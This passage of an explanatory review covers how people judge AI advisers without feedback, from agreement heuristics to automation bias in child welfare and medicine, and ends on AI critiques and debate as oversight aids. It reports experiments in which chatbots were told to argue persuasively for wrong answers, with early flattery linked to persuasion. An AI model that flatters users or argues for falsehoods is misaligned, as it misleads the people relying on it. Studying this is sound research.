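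Advice does change judges' decisions elsewhere. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that this is because judges take less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. The two results are compatible, because a large effect on borderline cases can still barely change the average over all cases. If Albright is right, a tool can change decisions without giving the judge new information, and testing the tool's accuracy would not reveal this.

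Trial results can also mislead, because a trial tests a tool together with how people use it. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers with employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations, so the trial showed that supplying the tool was not enough to change practice, but not whether the recommendations were any good. They also describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising scheme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the data and the advisers' work together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

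Randomising advice raises fewer ethical problems than randomising decisions, at least while nobody knows whether the advice helps, but it still takes many cases. To detect a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to 18%, with the same 5% and 80% standards as before, a trial needs about 6,000 people in each half, so a smaller trial that finds "little overall effect" may have missed a difference that matters. Judges who see the advice in half of their cases may also learn its logic and apply it to the other half, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Randomising also requires many similar decisions, and the flood-wall planners have only one.

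## How do people judge an AI tool when nothing shows whether it was right?

Audits and trials need an organisation with many similar cases. A single user rarely has that, and usually has to decide how far to trust a tool long before there is any evidence about it. Users therefore tend to compare the tool's answer with their own opinion. The tool seems competent if the two agree, but if they differ, the user has to guess which of them is wrong. Psychologists first studied this habit with human advisers, and more recently with machine-learning models and chatbots.

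### What a person can learn from agreement

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *a*, and a tool does so with probability *b*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the tool is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the person gets wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The formula comes from Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. If the person is right 70% of the time and the tool 90%, they agree on 66% of questions (63% where both are right and 3% where both are wrong). Someone who counts every disagreement as the tool's mistake will put its accuracy at 66% and decide that it is slightly less accurate than they are. Even a perfect tool would agree with this person only 70% of the time.

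People can still rank tools correctly by how often each one agrees with them, but this takes many more questions than checking against the right answers. A tool that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with the same person on 58% of questions, compared with 66% for the tool that is right 90% of the time. By the 5% and 80% standards used earlier for comparing tools, a person needs about 33 questions to tell the two apart if they see the right answers, and about 290 if they see only whether the tool agrees with them.

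The signal also depends on how good the person is. Each extra 10 points of accuracy in the tool adds 10 × (2*a* − 1) points of agreement, which is 4 points for someone who is right 70% of the time and nothing at all for someone who is right half the time. Agreement alone can't even show which of the two is better, because the formula is symmetrical. A 90% person with a 70% tool would see the same 66%. (With three or more independent judges, the pattern of agreement can reveal how accurate each one is, but a person with one tool makes only two.)

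All this assumes that the tool's errors are independent of the user's. A tool that is right 70% of the time and makes exactly the same mistakes as its user looks perfect, because the two always agree. Even a much smaller overlap can mislead. If the user and the tool are each right 70% of the time and err independently, both are wrong on 9% of questions. If both were wrong on 13%, they would agree 66% of the time, and the 70% tool would look just as good as the 90% tool. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that people who read the same news and share the same biases will often make the same mistakes. A chatbot that has read the user's opinion before answering could easily repeat the user's mistakes too.

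Whether an adviser agrees with you can be better evidence of its accuracy when you are confident in your own answer. If you are 80% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees, it has only a 20% chance of being right. If you were guessing, you learn nothing about the adviser from the disagreement. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people weight agreement by their own confidence, and they call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

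Suppose the 70% person is right 90% of the time on half the questions, guesses on the other half, and knows which half is which. On the guesses, every tool matches the person's answers half the time. On the rest, the 90% tool matches them 82% of the time and the 70% tool 66%. That gap of 16 points is double the original 8, so about 60 of these questions, or about 120 in all, are enough to tell the tools apart. Using confidence this way works only if the person really is right more often when confident. It also makes one kind of shared error worse, because a tool gets the most credit for repeating the person's most confident mistakes.

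### When agreement and accuracy come apart

Pescetelli and Yeung ran three experiments to test whether people use agreement like this. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, then said which box held more and how sure they were. They then heard an adviser's recorded opinion and gave a final answer. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 71% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. The researchers measured trust by ratings and influence by how far each adviser moved participants' confidence.

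In the first experiment, 46 participants got advice from each of four advisers about 100 times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Their errors were independent of the participant's, so by the formula the more accurate pair would agree with the participant on roughly 62% of trials and the less accurate pair on roughly 54%. Even without the feedback tone, the more accurate advisers had more influence. So did advisers who were always right when they said they were sure, compared with advisers whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, although with 23 people in each they could easily have missed one. Trust ratings in the group without feedback showed the same pattern but fell just short of statistical significance.

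The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, because it nearly always disagreed when the participant was wrong. Another was right only 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, because it agreed with most of the participant's mistakes.

The first of these advisers is far more useful. Someone who starts out 70% likely to be right should be 92% sure once it agrees. If it disagrees, their chance of being right drops to 38%, so they should switch answers. Agreement from the second adviser should make them very slightly less confident, because it agrees a little more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

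Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, regardless of accuracy. With feedback, their ratings depended mainly on accuracy, but they still preferred advisers who agreed with them, even when the feedback could have shown them that another adviser was just as accurate.

The results for influence differed slightly from what participants reported. In the group without feedback, agreement mattered most, but accurate advisers still had somewhat more influence than inaccurate ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance. So participants may have picked up something about accuracy that they didn't report when asked. Pescetelli and Yeung think participants did this by drawing on their own confidence. People tend to be more confident when they are right, and the accurate advisers agreed with participants more often when the participants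 were right. A simple computer model that weighted agreement by participants' stated confidence could distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, while a model that only counted agreements barely could.

In the third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, the researchers created three advisers who were each right about 70% of the time and agreed with the participant about 58% of the time. They differed only in when they agreed. When the participant was correct, the first adviser agreed more often if the participant was sure, the second agreed more often if the participant was unsure, and the third agreed equally often either way. Without feedback, people trusted the first adviser most, although its lead over the second was not statistically reliable. With feedback, they trusted the first least and the second most. The second was also the most informative, because confirmation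 is more useful to someone in doubt than to someone who is already sure.

People often choose which adviser to consult, as well as how much weight to give the advice. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let participants choose between an accurate adviser and one who tended to agree with them. Most people chose the accurate adviser when they received feedback, but preferences varied widely when they didn't. This means that some people will keep consulting the less accurate adviser when they get no feedback, though the effect is weaker than it would be if people generally preferred agreement.

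People can also benefit too little from the better adviser. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter on the same line of research, reports a dots experiment in which participants got no feedback while learning about their advisers. After hearing an adviser who was right 80% of the time, they improved on their initial accuracy of 71% by about 3 percentage points, when copying the adviser would have improved it by 9.

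### Advice in the form of numbers

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, and suggested that this is because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. They also found that people form a view of an adviser quickly, and that advisers can lose a good reputation more easily than they can gain one.

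Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants guessed the years of historical events and received advice as a single year with a range around it. As Jones and colleagues describe the study, participants could learn which advisers were better without seeing the correct dates. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested three ways they might have done this. A very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, shows that the adviser doesn't know the answer. An implausible date, such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution, also reveals ignorance. And a guess of 1778 might match something the participant half remembers, which makes the adviser seem knowledgeable even though the participant couldn't have produced the date.

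A yes-or-no answer reveals much less, because an expert and someone who knows nothing about the subject can both say yes. The agreement formula shows part of the difference. Someone who is right half the time on yes-or-no questions agrees with every independent tool half the time, whatever the tool's accuracy. If the same questions have five possible answers each, everyone's accuracy stays the same, and the wrong answers are spread evenly, that person will agree with a 90% accurate tool about 46% of the time and with a 70% accurate tool about 39% of the time. This is because the person and the tool seldom choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

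The flood-wall planners would therefore learn more about their model if it gave a predicted rise with a range than if it only recommended building high. They would notice at once that a forecast of 40 metres was wrong, but the number alone would not show them that a forecast of 40 centimetres should have been 70.

### Tools of equal accuracy

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge a machine-learning model in the same way as the recorded human voices in the dots experiments. They recruited people online to predict the results of real speed dates. For each date, participants read a profile of the two people, predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again, saw the model's prediction, and gave a final answer. Correct final answers could earn a bonus, but in the first experiment participants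 never learned whether any answer was correct.

People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 questions and had mostly given the same answer to each. The majority answer was right on 14 of the 20. Lu and Yin set the predictions of three models by hand so that each was also right on 14 questions, but one matched the majority answer on every question, one on 70% of them and one on 40%. Participants didn't always choose the majority answer themselves, so they agreed with the three models 90%, 67% and 45% of the time.

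The model that always matched the majority is the mediocre tool from the earlier example, which shares all of its user's mistakes, so it could not have corrected any error that most people made. The model that matched the majority 40% of the time was right whenever it agreed with them and half the time when it disagreed. Its disagreements corrected all six of the majority's mistakes but introduced six new ones. A user who could tell which disagreements were correct would have gained a great deal from this model.

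On ten further questions, where people felt unsure and all three models made identical predictions, the 301 participants relied more on the model that had agreed with them more. Their switch rate was about half a standard deviation higher in the high-agreement group than in the low-agreement group, a moderate effect. If the rates were roughly bell-shaped, a random member of the high-agreement group would have switched more often than a random member of the low-agreement group about 64% of the time. Participants relied more on the agreeing model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. They also thought it was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand, although all three models were equally accurate.

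Lu and Yin's second experiment, with 466 new participants, repeated this with one addition. After the first 20 questions, participants learned what share the model had got right, either 50% or 80%, but not which ones. From then on, those told 80% relied on the model more than those told 50%, with a switch rate about a third of a standard deviation higher. How often the model had agreed with participants no longer had a reliable effect on reliance.

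A single overall accuracy figure was therefore enough to stop people from using the agreement heuristic to decide how much to follow a model, but agreement still affected their impression of it. When the disclosed accuracy was 80%, people rated the model that agreed with them as more competent and reliable. They followed it slightly less than the model that had often disagreed, though this difference was not statistically reliable. Lu and Yin offer a sensible explanation for why people might follow it less. A person who learns that a model was right 80% of the time, and remembers disagreeing with it on half the questions, has reason to doubt their own judgement.

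Someone has to know the right answers to calculate an accuracy figure. Users may also accept a figure calculated on cases different from their own, as a hospital might have done with the Epic Sepsis Model.

Lu and Yin's third experiment suggests that people don't simply weight agreement by confidence, with confident agreement always raising their reliance on a model and confident disagreement always lowering it. The experiment held agreement roughly constant and varied whether people agreed and disagreed with the model on questions they felt sure about. Disagreeing on those questions reduced people's reliance on a model that had otherwise agreed with them when they felt sure. It made no reliable difference when the model had agreed with them only on questions they found hard. People in that situation also thought less of their own accuracy, which may have made them slower to blame the model.

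This result is weaker than the other two because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, and Lu and Yin had to exclude about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable. It is still a reason not to treat the heuristic as a precise formula that people follow.

### A chatbot with a reason for every answer

Advisers in those studies gave opinions without arguments, whereas chatbots explain their answers and respond to objections. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people could judge such an adviser over repeated conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that the company has since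 withdrawn. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser was right four times, twice or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people adopted its answer.

| Experiment and condition | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
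|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: chatbot, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint, feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint, no feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: chatbot, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

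In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation, and their final choices reflected the adviser's record. But after four wrong answers in a row, the adviser still persuaded 61% of them, including on questions where it was wrong again. The fifth question was one the student had felt least sure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. In Experiment 2, 128 other students had the same conversations without seeing the correct answers, and the adviser's record made no difference to their final choices.

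The two experiments took place at different times, so differences between the students could have contributed to the results. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made it much harder for the adviser to change students' minds on the last question. The researchers picked the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the adviser had been right before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, 38% did so if the adviser had been right before and 48% if it had been wrong. That 10-point difference is well within what chance would produce, so the adviser's record had no detectable effect on students who got no feedback.

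In these figures, people were more likely to give up a correct answer on the advice of the adviser with a perfect record when they had feedback (67%) than when they didn't (38%). They had learned, correctly, that the adviser was usually right, but they couldn't tell from four correct answers that the fifth would be false. The experimenters engineered that situation, and a tool with a good record would normally deserve the extra trust. But feedback on past cases mostly teaches people how often to follow a tool, so it doesn't reduce the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues found to be the larger problem in their reanalysis.

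The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. Overall, the chatbot persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. A perfect record made the chatbot much more persuasive but barely helped the human advisers. The researchers had assigned these advisers answers to argue for, and Jones and colleagues suggest that they often explained correct answers so poorly that they got little credit for being right.

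People could sometimes tell when a chatbot was arguing for something false. In the first two experiments combined, the chatbot's first conversation, before it had any track record, persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 57% when it was false. Among the students in Experiment 3 who got no feedback, the first-conversation rates were 65% and 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. An analysis of all four experiments suggests that the difference between true and false answers depends on how confident people are initially. It was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their own answer and close to zero for those who were 50% confident. These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because Jones and colleagues made them after the fact.

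In Jones and colleagues' second and third experiments, students without feedback resisted many of the false claims in the early conversations, yet by the end they were as ready to follow the same adviser as students whose adviser had told the truth. The researchers suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In Experiment 2, some suspicion appeared in a closing survey, where students said the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the others, but it did not show in whose answers they adopted. Pescetelli and Yeung found the opposite pattern in their second experiment, where behaviour showed traces of learning and ratings showed none. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff can recognise a bad tool should probably look at both how they rate the tool and whether they follow it.

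The percentages may not hold in other settings. All the results without feedback come from psychology students at one American university, who had five short conversations in a single session, answered questions with only two options, and weren't paid for correct answers. A tool instructed to be wrong every time is also unusual, and one that makes occasional accidental errors would give people different evidence to judge it by.

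### Why the experiments disagree about learning without feedback

Differences in what people had to learn from explain much of the apparent conflict between these experiments. The two older studies appear to show that people can learn an adviser's quality without feedback, while Jones and colleagues appear to show that they can't.

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the student had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two wrongly, all with high confidence. An adviser that is always right would agree with the two correct answers and disagree with the two wrong ones, while an adviser that is always wrong would do the reverse. Either way, the student would see two agreements and two disagreements, all on answers they were confident in. Anyone who judged the advisers by agreement, even weighting it by confidence, could not tell the best possible adviser from the worst.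 The researchers balanced the questions this way deliberately, and they mention that it may have prevented this kind of learning.

In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, by contrast, errors were independent and the better advisers agreed more, so people who followed agreement trusted the right advisers. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, agreement was unrelated to accuracy, and people who followed it trusted one model more than another without good reason. The habit of trusting advisers who agree would produce all three results. People with this habit appear to be learning when agreement tracks accuracy, biased when it doesn't, and indifferent when every adviser agrees equally often.

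The users' own knowledge matters for the same reason. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants were right about 71% of the time and tended to be surer when they were right, so they had something to compare the advice with. In Experiments 1 and 2, Jones and colleagues' students got 49% of the original 30 questions right. Across all four experiments, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Even if the researchers had chosen the questions at random, these people could have learned very little from whether the advice matched their own answers. People often ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know it well, which puts them in roughly the same position.

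The results probably differ from Yaniv and Kleinberger's partly because of the type of answer. Their advisers could reveal poor judgment by giving an absurd date or a uselessly wide range. Experience also differed, since Pescetelli and Yeung's participants heard each adviser about 100 times, while the students heard theirs four times before the question that counted. By the calculation above, even 100 encounters are few for detecting a difference in plain agreement, and four are far too few. More conversations would not have helped, though, as long as the researchers kept agreement balanced.

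The remaining explanation is persuasion. A fluent argument might lead people to accept an answer that would otherwise look foolish, and Jones and colleagues give this as one reason why their students learned less than Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, early flattery was associated with successful persuasion, even after controlling for how the person had opened the discussion. But conversation can't be the main reason the adviser's record had no detectable effect without feedback. In Experiment 3, the record also made no detectable difference without feedback among students who got only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no argument (19% against 16%).

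Conversation may help people recognize a false claim. During the early questions of Experiment 3, among students without feedback, the chatbot persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. There was no such gap with the one-line hints. The chatbot's attempts to defend false answers seem to have exposed the weaknesses in those answers, at least to students who already believed the true one.

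None of these experiments shows what happens when a chatbot gives reasons for its answers and agreement with the user is some evidence that it is right, which is the usual situation outside the laboratory. A hydrologist discussing next week's river levels with a chatbot knows enough to notice when its reasons for disagreeing are bad. The same hydrologist asking about the ice sheets in 2060 is closer to the students' position. The chatbot may sound equally confident on both subjects, but its agreement with the hydrologist about river levels is poor evidence that it is right about ice sheets.

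## When do people catch a wrong recommendation by checking it?

The hydrologist can check the chatbot's answer against the gauge records, which is better than only noting whether the chatbot agrees. Some errors will show up this way years before any outcome does.

Suppose the flood-wall forecast is too low. The model may have read one gauge's metres as feet, given a rise of 40 centimetres in its summary but 70 in a table further down, or left out that the land under the harbour is sinking. A planner with the gauge records, the full output and a land survey could find any of these mistakes in an afternoon. But the forecast may instead be too low because the model assumes that an ice sheet will stay intact until 2060, and it won't. The planner can check whether that assumption was reasonable on the evidence of 2026, but only the outcome can show that it was false.

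To correct a visible error, a checker needs information that didn't come from the tool, enough knowledge to interpret it, time to look, and the authority to overrule the tool. A shortage of any one of these can let the error through. Suppose planners check 60% of a tool's recommendations, notice 70% of the visible errors in the ones they check, and are free to act on 80% of what they notice. They will correct 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, of the visible errors. Training that raised the share they notice from 70% to 90% would raise the share they correct to only about 43%.

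When people fail to catch a wrong recommendation, it is usually because they accept the machine's output and overlook or discount information that contradicts it. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of items in public records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

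The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for parts of some families' histories, so workers had been seeing wrong scores. It would have been unethical to show workers wrong scores for real families as an experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the accident to find out whether workers had followed the wrong scores. They recalculated the score the model should have shown for each call, and compared it with the score on the worker's screen and with what the worker did. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation.

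The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but among calls that should have been labeled mandatory under the model's own rules, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

| What the worker's screen showed | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|
| A mandatory label (all cases) | 66% |
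| A mandatory label that was a mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, against 34% of all mandatory labels. That is a modest difference. They did much better with scores that were too low. Among cases that deserved a mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. What investigators found also supports the workers' choices. Of the investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest. (This is a selective outcome, since nobody visited the families whom workers screened out.)

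"Wrong" in this study means different from the score the model should have shown, which was only a prediction. A worker who overrode a correctly calculated score may have been right about the family. Most of the errors were small, so in many cases a worker could accept the wrong score and still make the same decision. Some of the differences came from records that changed as a case developed, for example when the county identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. In those cases, the caller may already have told the worker what was later entered in the database.

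The data also can't show that workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. Workers who gave more weight to the phone call and the family's file than to the score would have produced the same pattern. Whether they noticed makes no difference to the family, but it matters to the county, because a worker who works around a bad score without noticing the error won't report it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers were helped by having access to the underlying records, which still contained the history missing from the tool's inputs, and by having learned the job before the tool existed. Nobody knows whether people hired since then would do as well. The tool also displayed no reasons for its scores. If it had displayed the inputs, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

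Later research on such tools mostly supports leaving workers free to disagree. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a later Allegheny study in which the tool alone would have made racially biased decisions, and workers reduced the bias by overriding it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult the score for some families and not for others. For families whose score they could consult, children's hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

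The Colorado trial has a better measure of success than the Allegheny study, because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. But it didn't test whether the teams caught errors. The teams didn't investigate more of the families with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that having the score freed them to talk about what it left out, such as a recent change in the household. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but they had to infer this because no county would let an algorithm decide by itself.

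### Professionals who followed wrong advice

Doctors have done worse in experiments. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

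The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores fell by about 28 points on each of those cases. The errors lowered scores even though the physicians had been trained and were free to ignore the tool.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very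 experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These radiologists had the image, the training to read it and full authority to disagree, but they still missed errors. Access to the raw material therefore can't fully explain why workers in Allegheny caught errors. The call workers also had information from a caller, who had just told them about the family before they saw the score. The measures differ too. Inexperienced radiologists got four in five of the misleading cases wrong by a fixed standard, while the 57% of mistaken mandatory labels that ended in an investigation include many cases that workers would have investigated anyway.

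Researchers find less harm in experiments where the AI makes fewer errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of a tool for reading lung tissue, the researchers planted no errors. The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, reports a rate of about 7% for clear cases of automation bias. Time pressure didn't make these cases more frequent, though the sample contained too few to be sure. It did make them worse, because people moved closer to the wrong output when hurried.

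The effort of checking affects whether people catch errors, even without time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

An AI agent's work is harder to check because it involves many steps, any of which could be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an agent's step-by-step log missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

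### Explanations

An explanation can turn one claim that is hard to check into several that are easier to check. If an AI gives a radiologist only a diagnosis, she has no stated reason to test, but if it adds that the mass contains calcium, she can look for calcium in the scan. A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer sound well considered.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in different tasks. In one, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test with help from an AI whose answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw the AI's explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI itself. They accepted more of its correct answers (89% against 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% against 28%). Even with explanations,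 the best aid in the experiment, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Twenty-seven participants got 37% right on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, those given written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group that had AI help, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. A likely reason for the contrast with logic questions is that people can check a verbal argument against the wording of a logic question, but have to solve a visual puzzle again to check a description of its pattern.

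Evidence from doctors is harder to interpret. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, now a very old model, were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation were 5 points more accurate, which could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

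Their own figures give that conclusion little support. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when they saw a diagnosis without it. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When the researchers looked only at cases where the model did equally well in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The explanations may have helped mainly because they came with better answers and made radiologists more willing to accept those answers.

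A third format listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who used it were about as accurate as those without AI, but they followed wrong advice far more often than with the other formats. They gave the model's top answer in 63% to 80% of cases when it was wrong. Doctors use such lists to keep an open mind, but the AI's list seems to have had the opposite effect.

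### Recording one's own judgement first

People who write down their own answer before seeing the tool's can compare the two, and can't mistake the tool's idea for their own. They can also see from any disagreement which cases to look at again. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues in which this step reduced overreliance.

*AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI models as a source of second medical opinions, describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. The trial supports consulting the AI, but it doesn't show that doctors should form their own opinion first.

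Answering before seeing the AI's answer may also make people too attached to their own. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, 27 people solved each visual puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, knowing that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their final answers were right 49% of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying the AI. The more confident they were at first, the less willing they were to switch. Since nobody saw the AI's answer first, the experiment can't show how much of this reluctance came from answering first.

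Answering before consulting the AI gives little protection to people who don't know the subject, because a first answer that is close to a guess gives them no reason to resist the AI's. Jones and colleagues' students all answered before they talked to the chatbot. When they got no feedback, about nine in ten still adopted its answer on the question they were least sure about.

### Critiques from another AI

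A second AI system can also help by looking for flaws in the first one's work and showing the checker where they might be. This saves time and can supply knowledge that the checker lacks, but the checker may defer to the second system as well as the first.

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this with sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers chose the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time. The researchers then showed different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's work.

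People with no help judged 71% of claims correctly when the AI fact-checker was right and 62% when it was wrong. People who saw everything, including its verdict, did best when it was right, with up to 86% correct, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. People who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79% when the fact-checker was right and 64% when it was wrong, so the evidence alone helped them in the first case and didn't mislead them in the second.

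The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the researchers kept its high-confidence verdicts and gave the other 280 sentences, along with the quotations, to groups of people. This works only if the fact-checker's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, as it mostly was here.

In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score together now made them less accurate than working alone. An organisation that tests a checking aid on new staff and then leaves it in place could harm their work without knowing it.

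A critique can be as simple as a coloured light. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on how three AI models from different families rated the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. It also probably overstates the method's benefit, because people inserted the errors, and other AI models may find these easier to spot than errors they would have made themselves.

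Critiques can also pull everyone towards the same view. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a study of scientific reviewing, four people who worked from an AI-written critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish anything, but we would expect this narrower spread if the critique had replaced their separate judgements.

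### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to decide which criticisms are valid, without having to find them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, whether right or wrong, as Jones and colleagues' chatbot did.

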